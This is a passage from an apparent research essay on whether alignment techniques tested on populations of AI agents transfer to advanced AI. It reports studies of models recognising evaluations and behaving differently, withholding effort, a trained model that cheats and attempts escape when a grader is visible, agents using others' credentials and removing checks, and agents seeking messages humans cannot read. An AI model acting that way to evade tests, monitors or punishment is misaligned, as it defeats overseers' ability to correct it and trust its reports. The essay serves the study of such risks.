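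An experimenter could look for it by switching off the fines partway through a run, telling the firms, and continuing to measure collusion. *Institutional AI* reports no such test. Even if the firms kept competing, they might only be following notes they wrote to themselves in earlier rounds, so the experimenter would also have to test the same models with those notes erased.

Without such a test, the result is evidence only about how the agents behave under the institution. An operator can rely on it only while the detector works and the fines exceed what the agents stand to gain. It doesn't justify giving the same agents access to systems where nobody can check what they do.

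The researchers also suggest using the warnings and fines as training signals, which might produce agents that behave well even after enforcement stops. But the training would reward anything that avoids a fine, so if the detector missed two firms keeping prices high by limiting their output of both products, the models would learn to do that.

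## Whether a technique that works here would work on advanced AI

The fines in the simulated Cournot market reduced collusion among three small, cheap models that chose how much to produce. A company might rely on the same fines to restrain a far more capable trading agent in a real market. That agent would have a different base model, different surrounding software and much more to gain, and its rivals might run on untested models. A technique transfers if it keeps working through such changes, but any one of them could make it fail.

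Researchers have often tested changes of scenario, partner and base model, but they have hardly any results on high stakes.

### New scenarios and unfamiliar partners

An agent can learn to get along with the agents it trained with and still fail with others. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for this, built at DeepMind. The paper compares the problem to one faced by a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a minority or a majority on the road, or who else will be driving. The agents tested were neural networks that learned to play simple video games by trial and error, not language models.

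Melting Pot tests how agents behave among strangers in a world they already know. The agents first train together in one of 21 worlds, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back once the agents have picked a patch bare. They then stop learning and meet "background" agents, which the researchers trained separately and kept hidden until the test. In "resident" mode the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In "visitor" mode they are the minority, which shows whether they can fit in with local customs. Another mode fills the world with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

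Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In two games that reward coordination, some of these "prosocial" agents did about as well in training as selfish agents, but did worse with strangers. They had only met other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. Their performance in training was therefore a poor guide to their performance with other agents. Prosocial agents also scored lower overall. However, in a game where somebody has to clean a shared river, only prosocial agents learned to do much better than chance.

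*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. In a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation: haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing games of trust on a reality show. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, so the teams could change only the software around it. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored their agents on 14 hidden ones with new settings and partners.

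The average score was 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 is the best. Only five agents clearly beat a baseline "rational agent". Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to the practice scenarios. But the hidden scenarios changed both the setting and the partners, so we can't tell which change lowered the scores. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced unusable answers, which a better model might not do. The hidden scenarios still belonged to the same five kinds of situation as the practice ones, so the contest only tested how agents handled fairly small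 changes.

The seed agents that argued for cooperation had similarly uneven results with new partners. Hsing and colleagues trained their seed on Qwen3-14B, but it also strongly influenced teams that ran on Llama. Among Mistral agents, one seed raised cooperation from 36% to 79% in the bare version of the Red-Black Game, but only from 42% to 52% in the dispute over computer chips. So a seed that works with one set of partners in several stories may still fail with other partners in one of those stories.

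### A different base model

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. The models were much more alike in games of pure coordination. A technique that only needs agents to settle on a shared convention may therefore carry over to other models more easily than one that needs them to give something up.

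A newer model from the same developer can behave very differently. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, while it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Defection nearly doubled between the two OpenAI models, from about 50% to 94%, which doesn't support Affonso's statement that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. But the company would still have little reason to trust tests it had run on the old model.

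A model's behaviour in one game is also weak evidence about its behaviour in another. Affonso found that models which cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

These experiments compare untreated models, so they show that models start from different points but not whether a technique would affect them differently. A technique could add 30 percentage points to every model's cooperation rate, or it could help only the models that were already fairly cooperative. Researchers can find out by running the same trial, with a control group, on each model. The Cournot experiment did this on a small scale, and the fines reduced collusion in all six pairings of its three models. This is evidence that the effect transfers between base models, though all three were of similar ability.

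### The software around the model

A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window and then carry it out as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites experiments that found this in agents with various tools and in agents that control a web browser. The paper criticises a common kind of safety test that describes a situation to a model in a few sentences and asks what it would do.

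An agent in that situation would have to piece the facts together from emails, files and messages, and nobody would point out the moral issue. It could build a harmful plan out of steps that each look harmless. It would adapt to the results of each step, and its memory and planning instructions would change how it reasoned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that ordinary alignment training has the same weakness as the questionnaires, because it mostly rewards short written answers.

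The most direct evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard training on human feedback to a misaligned model. Afterwards the model appeared aligned in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say nobody knows how large this gap usually is. They also doubt that training a model inside one agent program would fully solve the problem, since others can run the same model in a different one.

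The amount of memory agents have can affect whether they cooperate. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history the agents could see. In one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with a history length of 1, 59% with a length of 10, 71% with 20 and 25% with 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time at every length. Each figure is an average of three runs without explicit reasoning. The Red-Black Game lasts only ten rounds and the software deletes each discussion, while an OpenClaw agent's memory files can grow for months. A cooperative norm that holds in the game might not hold in an agent that keeps a long record of past betrayals.

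### More capable models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that cooperation does not reliably grow with ability, so techniques that work on weak agents may not work more easily on stronger ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents shared a pool, each contributed token was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

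| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
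| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model gave less on average than every non-reasoning model. The difference between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained when the researchers changed the game's settings and wording. But the models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and o3-mini gave more when it reasoned for longer. The figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

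The prompts also gave the agents no goal. One explanation from o1-mini was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, which is correct. Whether that makes it misaligned depends on whose payoff its user wanted it to maximise.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that ambiguity in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by telling ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue and letting them share information without losing anything. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted every finished task completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models tested, general ability hardly predicted the result, though eight models are too few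 to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues had software handle one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When software made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 was withholding information.

The results for o3-mini make this less certain. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs, but its performance fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The software asked the listed holders of each missing piece every round, so the agents may have failed to keep up with so many requests. Some of the apparent unwillingness may therefore be a result of the test itself.

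Explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that handled the task badly, while a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. A remedy chosen for one model's problem may therefore do little for the next model, even if both fail equally often.

Affonso's newer results don't show cooperation simply falling with ability, either. Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models cooperated at more similar rates, but their choices depended more on their partner's strategy. It also reports preliminary evidence that they are better at distinguishing similar-looking dilemmas with different incentives.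 If so, an experimenter can't assume that a capable agent will treat a real situation like the game it resembles.

### Stakes and the last round

The agents in these games play for points, and no researcher can safely offer them a real chance at money or power on a large scale. The closest evidence of how they would act given that chance comes from the last round of a game whose length the players know, when nobody can punish a betrayal.

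Affonso measured cooperation in each round of ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments.

The first nine rounds gave no sign of what Gemini 3 Pro would do next. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is more encouraging. The model may value cooperation in itself, but Affonso can't rule out that it failed to realize it could safely defect in the last round. The difference matters for transfer because a more capable model might still value cooperation but would probably realize that it could safely defect.

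In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect that high-risk industries may require agents to pass a test in a sealed economy before entering an open one. Such a test could easily miss agents that cheat only when cheating is safe, unless it included chances to cheat safely.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

We can use the payoffs of the Red-Black Game (3 points each for two Blacks, −3 each for two Reds, and 6 for Red against Black) to calculate how reliable punishment has to be. Suppose the game has no fixed end, unlike the ten-round version, and each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, so with δ = 0.9, ten points in the next round are worth nine now. Suppose also that the other team responds to a single betrayal by choosing Red forever.

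A team that always cooperates with a cooperative partner gets a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A team that betrays its partner gets 6 once and −3 in every later round, because Red is still its best response to Red. Its total is

6 − 3δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − δ) points, which is at least as much as betrayal when δ ≥ 1/3. With δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and betrayal −21, so even a purely selfish team should cooperate.

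This assumes that the punishment always lands. A capable agent might hide what it did, shift the blame or come back under another name. Suppose each later punishment lands only with probability *q*, and otherwise the partner goes on choosing Black and the betrayer takes another 6 points. The betrayer then averages −3*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 − 9*q* points in each later round, and the condition for cooperation becomes

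δq ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.37. If only 30% of punishments take effect, betrayal is worth 35.7 points, more than the 30 for cooperation. Because δ is always below 1, an agent that escapes more than two-thirds of its punishments does better by betraying, however much it cares about the future.

Higher stakes can have the same effect even if punishment never fails. Suppose the first betrayal earns *G* points instead of 6. With δ = 0.9, its total value is *G* − 27, so betraying is worth more than cooperating once *G* is greater than 57. A trial that never offers more than 6 points would not show this. And if the betrayal gives an agent power over whoever would punish it, *q* falls to zero as soon as the betrayal succeeds.

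Successful runs with small prizes and reliable punishment show that the threat of punishment works on agents that can't escape it. More runs of this kind wouldn't show whether the threat would also work on an agent able to avoid being punished.

### What each technique takes for granted

Other techniques rely on different assumptions about the agents, and these assumptions often held in the trials for reasons that may not apply to advanced AI.

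| Technique | What it assumes | Why this held in the trials or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agents | Other agents are open to persuasion | The teammates were fairly small models that often changed their votes after hearing an argument |
| Insurance, moderation and collusion detectors | The judge is at least as able as the agents it judges | The Cournot detector received every firm's exact output |
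| Deposits and fines | Offenders can afford a penalty larger than their gain | Software took the fines from the firms' simulated profits |
| Expulsion and refusal to trade | Agents depend on one another | The farms in Chassang's simulation needed both hops and barley to make beer |

Greater capability most directly threatens techniques that rely on a judge. These techniques depend on the gap between the judge and the agents, so a judge that improves as fast as the agents may remain good enough. But if the agents improve faster, they can learn what the judge misses. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend that overseers change the thresholds and keep them secret. They suggest AI judges for complex contracts, but note that agents may try to manipulate the judges.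 They also say that using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones needs more research.

Penalties are less reliable against more capable agents, which may gain more from an offence and be harder to catch. The deposits that Tomašev and colleagues would require before any high-stakes task have the same weakness.

An agent that depends on others loses something if they exclude it, but exclusion does little harm to an agent that can do all of their jobs itself or run copies of itself to do them. Broad abilities therefore weaken this restraint more than skill at any single task does. For example, a highly skilled trading agent that still needs someone else's data would be easier to restrain than a less skilled agent that doesn't need other agents.

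It is unclear how capability affects persuasion. A more capable agent might understand a good argument for cooperation better, or find its flaws faster. It might also persuade the seed to defect. In the Concordia contest, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, but these agents all ran on the same small model, so the contest can't show what happens when one side is far more capable than the other.

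A posting limit enforced by a server does not depend on any of these assumptions, but it still works only if the agents are not capable enough to break into the server or obtain unlimited accounts.

### If general intelligence arrives as a network

The argument so far has treated advanced AI as a more capable version of a single agent in the trials. Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI". In 2019, Eric Drexler similarly argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many specialised AI services than from one system.

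Their case begins with the uneven abilities of current models, which can solve some problems at the level of a doctoral researcher but fail at much easier ones. The best models are also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for specialists. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another let these specialists find each other and divide work.

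To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth, which can run code, to analyze them. The first agent would then write up the results. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do it alone. A network with enough different specialists might be able to do everything that people can.

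If this is right, a population of today's agents is an early version of the system people will have to align. Identity checks, deposits and limits on trade would then be ways of aligning AGI itself. The members would still depend on one another, and each might be weak enough for a judge to understand. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that such a network could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can record what agents send each other but can't easily read the thoughts of a single system.

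The testbed resembles the target in this way only if, among other things, the network reaches general ability before any single system does. Tomašev and colleagues support this partly by saying that most models can't handle software tasks that take people three hours or more, but that figure is out of date. In May 2026, the research organisation METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people 16 hours or more, with a 50% success rate. The economic argument for cheap specialists doesn't depend on this figure, but it explains why businesses would use many agents, not why a single general system would arrive later.

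The members also have to differ in useful ways. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, the blogger elsiejang1 argues that Moltbook is not a patchwork AGI because its agents are overwhelmingly copies of one Claude model running in the same OpenClaw software. The post offers no measurements to support this, but most of the controlled experiments do use copies of a single model. Variety also matters for safety. Tomašev and colleagues propose layers of protection that include market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and regulation. They expect these layers to work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. If the agents, monitors and AI judges all share a base model, one weakness could defeat several layers at once.

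No agent or small group can be allowed to dominate the network, because the problem would then again be controlling one powerful system. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could happen. A better orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others, could make the network much more capable very quickly, and a tightly connected group could become what they call an "intelligence core".

Finally, the rules have to stay outside the agents' control. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI could take over the systems meant to govern it, or produce more decisions than human reviewers can check. In that case, Yudkowsky's objection about the first critical try would apply to the whole network, even if each agent were harmless alone.

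They also warn that people might not notice when a network reached general ability, and propose tracking which tasks the network can routinely solve that no single member can. Experimenters could make the same comparison in a testbed by giving each task to the group and then to every agent alone. If the best agent did as well as the group, the testbed would not yet resemble a patchwork AGI. If the group did much better, experiments on it would be more relevant to this scenario, but experimenters would have to repeat them as the network grew, because a larger network with better specialists would be more capable than the one already tested.

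## Whether agents behave in a test as they would elsewhere

Comparing a network's results with those of its members is useful only if the agents act in the test much as they would in real use. They may not, either because they are playing a part that the prompt or setting suggests, or because they recognise the test and change their behaviour. An agent that recognises the test and behaves as usual still gives a true result, but testers can't easily distinguish it from one that changes its behaviour.

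### One threatening post

Suppose an agent on Moltbook writes, "Humans should remember who holds their passwords," and its owner did not influence the post, which is a large assumption on that site. A worried reader would conclude that the agent is hostile and would misuse the passwords given the chance.

The agent could instead be playing a role. A forum for machines is a strong cue for a model trained on science fiction to write like a rebellious machine, but the same agent might be polite on a forum for accountants.

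The agent may have noticed that a site full of AI agents looks like an experiment and still written what it would have written anyway, so recognising a test does not by itself explain the post. If the agent did act on its suspicion, it may have guessed that researchers wanted to see a rebellious AI, or decided that a threat was harmless because no real person was involved. The same suspicion could also lead an agent to keep quiet, and researchers would then never see the most worrying post.

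Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is hostile | Give it ordinary work with a chance to misuse a password unnoticed | It misuses the password, whatever its personality file says |
| It is playing a part | Move it to a forum with a different style, or rewrite its personality file | The threats stop |
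| It recognises a test but ignores this | Add or remove signs of a test | It mentions testing more or less often, but the threats don't change |
| It recognises a test and acts on this | Add or remove signs of a test | The threats become more or less common |

Each comparison takes many runs, because an agent may write a threat once and never again. The check for hostility is also the easiest one for an agent to fool, since a capable agent might see an unguarded password as bait.

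### Real causes and real effects

In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), Scott Alexander asks whether an agent's post has real causes and effects, and sets aside what the agent truly feels. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, the complaint has a real cause if the agent is working on one and complains more when the project has more bugs. It has a real effect if the agent picks a shop over a cryptocurrency site when its owner later lets it choose. If both are true, "the agent is annoyed by the project" is a fair summary, whether or not the agent feels anything.

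For the threatening post, a researcher would check whether the agent has its owner's passwords and whether it writes such posts more often after disputes with the owner. The effects of an agent's actions matter more for safety than what it posts. An agent that regularly posts threats but handles the passwords properly is less worrying than one that posts harmless messages and copies the passwords to another server.

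Alexander found few real effects in the site's first days. One agent thanked another for a new workflow and said it used to spend weeks debating designs, which no AI at the time could do. Three agents planned a strike for 1 March, and he wrote that even a small one would make him take the site more seriously. To see how much of the behaviour came from the Reddit-like setting, he also looked at an imitation of the message board 4chan, where agents used the quoting style correctly but were not especially offensive. The setting seems to have shaped the form of their posts more than the content, though this is one reader's impression of a few posts.

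If an agent's behavior has no effects, that may only mean it had no opportunity to cause any. An agent can also cause serious effects while playing a role, and the fact that it was acting would hardly matter to those affected. Alexander imagines someone who plays a barbarian warlord at a fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor.

A disposition is a tendency that shows up in many settings, while role-playing may depend on particular ones. Learning that an agent was only role-playing is still not very reassuring, because researchers need to know which settings prompt the role-playing and whether the agent will encounter them in real use.

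*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a clear case of behaviour that depends on the setting. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, to see what badly designed tasks do to a model. They called it "Hacker Opus". It cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. However, the researchers could get it to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. Testers who only held ordinary conversations with the model would have missed the problem, and those who only used a visible grader would have overestimated how badly it treats ordinary users.

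### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

By 2025, models were good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that asked nine models to tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for human reviewers. The models also mistook real conversations for tests too often.

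In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to build a test that models could not recognise. They had a model act as a research assistant inside an AI company, asked it to help change or monitor an AI model, and gave it chances to sabotage the work. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and produced the results of the assistant's commands. To make this realistic, the team copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

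They then needed to know whether a model recognised a test by its task or by its simulated surroundings. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks in them, and ran the same tasks through the simulator. This gave them real and simulated versions of ordinary work, alongside the simulated sabotage scenarios.

The researchers measured models' recognition of tests in two ways. They searched the sabotage transcripts for unprompted mentions of a possible test by a model. They also asked models directly, either by showing them two transcripts and asking which was more likely to be a test, or by loading one transcript as the model's own history and asking whether it came from a test.

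| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without and with reasoning | Telling simulated from real work on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% and 17.1% | 62% correct |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% and 36.3% | At or below chance |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Generally lower than the other two Claude models | At or below chance |
| GPT-5 | Never, but its reasoning was hidden | Not tested |

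The last column gives results for pairs of transcripts, where guessing would be right half the time. The simulator was therefore hard to recognise when the task was ordinary. In the sabotage scenarios, the models could distinguish the test from real work, often because the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, since a test of a rare, dangerous situation has to include that situation. They add that this is not a problem if the same situation would also make the model suspicious in real use.

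They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but human reviewers checked a sample of these and found false alarms. The two newer Claude models often refused to help with the safety research, for instance when the research would have reduced a model's tendency to protect itself. These refusals were open, so they don't count as sabotage, but they left the models fewer chances to commit it.

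A model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught might have passed. The scenarios covered a limited set of research tasks, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise the scenarios more easily. The real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own, so differences in writing style may have affected the comparison. People at an institute that tests AI may also do work that looks unusually like a test.

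Another limitation is that the simulator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again if a model mentioned a test. This can make the scenario more convincing, but it also favours conversations in which the model suspects a test and doesn't say so. Souly and colleagues think this effect is small for current models.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish measurements of evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Recent measurements mostly show an increase. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports still more signs in that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose card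 OpenAI published in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* describes a large increase in Google's newest model. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

Argon also supplied an example of a model apparently acting on its suspicion. The model decided against tampering with a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This counts as good behaviour in a test, but the stated reason would not apply if the model expected nobody to write the paper.

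A model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says further analysis suggests that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same problem with a later model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A drop in how often a model mentions tests could therefore mean that the tests have become more realistic, or that the model still recognises them but says so less often.

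OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. In one test, OpenAI hid an extra answer as bait in the software around a difficult hacking task. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra never took it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took it most of the time, but Astra also reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. The result could mean that Astra is better behaved or that it is better at spotting bait. OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

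### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested and observing how it behaves. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when this awareness was removed and less common when it was added. If so, tests make those models look safer than they are.

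Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing internal signals associated with recognising tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, this made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with these signals suppressed, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without suppression.

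OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

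The agent's success depended on what it guessed the test was for. When it guessed correctly that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. In an experiment that supports this explanation, telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

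The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, the finding means that researchers can't correct a test score by assuming that suspicious agents always behave better. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes, so a test that misjudges how often every model fails may still help researchers choose between them.

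### How much a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what recognition can cost. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned, and an aligned system passes the test 95% of the time. If a misaligned system passes only 30% of the time, the probability that a system that passes is misaligned is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

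If misaligned systems usually recognise the test and behave well, they might pass 90% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.18 / 0.94, or about 19%, so the researcher learns almost nothing from the pass.

More tests of the same kind don't help much. Even if ten such tests were independent, passing all of them would lower the probability of misalignment only to about 13%. A single pass on the test that misaligned systems usually fail would lower it further. In practice, a system that recognises the first of the ten tests is likely to recognise the other nine, so passing all ten would probably lower the probability even less.

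A failed test is weaker evidence of misalignment when agents misjudge the test's purpose, as OpenAI's models did. With the original numbers, a failure raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to about 78%. If aligned systems pass only 60% of the time because they misjudge the purpose, a failure raises it to only about 30%.

### Suspicion and an audience in a population

In a population, one agent's suspicion that it is being tested can spread to all the others. Suppose 50 agents share a forum, and each independently has a 5% chance per day of posting that the place looks like a test. The chance that at least one does so on the first day is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. By the second day, agents that would never have become suspicious by themselves may have read the post and saved it in their memory files. Testing each agent alone would miss this spread and make suspicion seem rare.

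Souly and colleagues' simulator could go back to an earlier point when a model became suspicious. If an agent shared its suspicion in a forum post, an experimenter would have to rewind every agent that had read it, which is possible in a closed world but not on an open network. Deleting the post might itself look suspicious. It is safer to keep the run, record which agents saw the post, and compare their behaviour before and after seeing it with that of agents that did not see it. The AISI and OpenAI studies did not test agents on a shared forum, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly suspicion would spread.

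Moltbook's agents also have a human audience, and some write about it. Alexander describes an influential agent called Eudaemon_0 that campaigned for encrypted messages which "humans watching the feed" could not read. He later learned that the agent's user had made the messaging app it preferred, which made the campaign look less like a plan for secrecy. Whatever the motive, the agent took account of human readers in its posts.

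An audience may lead an agent to play to its readers or to avoid writing things that would get it into trouble. A study of how agents behave on public forums should include these effects, since real forums have readers too, but they distort the results when a researcher uses public posts to predict how agents will negotiate in private. A fairer test would give the same agents public and private channels and compare what they write in each, though the agents might well guess that the experimenter reads both.

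### Adversaries that stop attacking

Agents can also fail to play a role that a test depends on. One experiment tested whether democratic procedures could protect a group from sabotage. Ten agents spent 30 rounds deciding how to invest shared resources, using unreliable forecasts. They voted directly, elected representatives, or delegated their votes to others. Between 0% and 90% of the agents had instructions to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable.

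The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite these instructions, and the procedures broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. Because the attacks were weak, this result is less encouraging about voting than it might seem. If four of ten agents have orders to sabotage the group but each does so in only a quarter of the rounds, the group faces an average of one active saboteur per round. The experimenters acknowledged the problem and planned to find better ways of getting the agents to attack.

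A test that relies on prompted adversaries can make an institution look much stronger than it is, because the adversaries may stop attacking halfway through, while a real scammer who wants money would continue. The experimenter should measure what the attackers actually do, for example by counting harmful votes, and report the result relative to that number. Simple programs that attack every time would provide a more reliable minimum level of pressure, although they could not invent new tricks. Training can also produce more persistent attackers, such as the seed agents that argued for defection in the Red-Black Game.

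### Partial remedies

Developers can make tests more realistic, but OpenAI warns that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so newer models may recognize a test that earlier ones took as real. Researchers who reuse an old testbed with a new base model would have to measure test awareness again before comparing the results.

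Using real material helps make a test realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which a new model continues de-identified conversations from real use. For agents, another language model imitates the responses of their tools, and any mistake it makes can reveal the simulation. Populations are harder to simulate because as soon as one agent writes something different from the original record, the other agents' recorded replies no longer fit, and the experimenter has to simulate those as well.

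Monitoring agents as they do real work largely avoids artificial settings. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the agent would have done next. OpenAI therefore also uses auditing agents, which repeatedly change the task and surroundings to look for misbehaviour. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records. Because the auditors alter the settings, they can show that a model is capable of such behaviour but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

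These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than passing the same test again. A researcher could compare how a group of agents behaves in a disguised trial, in a trial the agents are told is a test, and in records of their ordinary work. If the agents keep a rule only when told they are being tested, they probably keep it because they know someone is checking. If they keep it in all three settings, there is better evidence that they would keep it elsewhere, though an agent waiting for a much larger opportunity could also do this.

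## What a test can do to the world outside it

Agents are less likely to recognise a test when its tools, websites and people are real, but any damage they do is then real too. The case for a proving ground depends on researchers being able to try remedies on present-day agents without too much expense or harm. The computing can be very cheap. At June 2025 prices, 116 runs of a simple simulated forum would have cost about $580, but that figure doesn't include any harm a trial might do to people who never took part in it.

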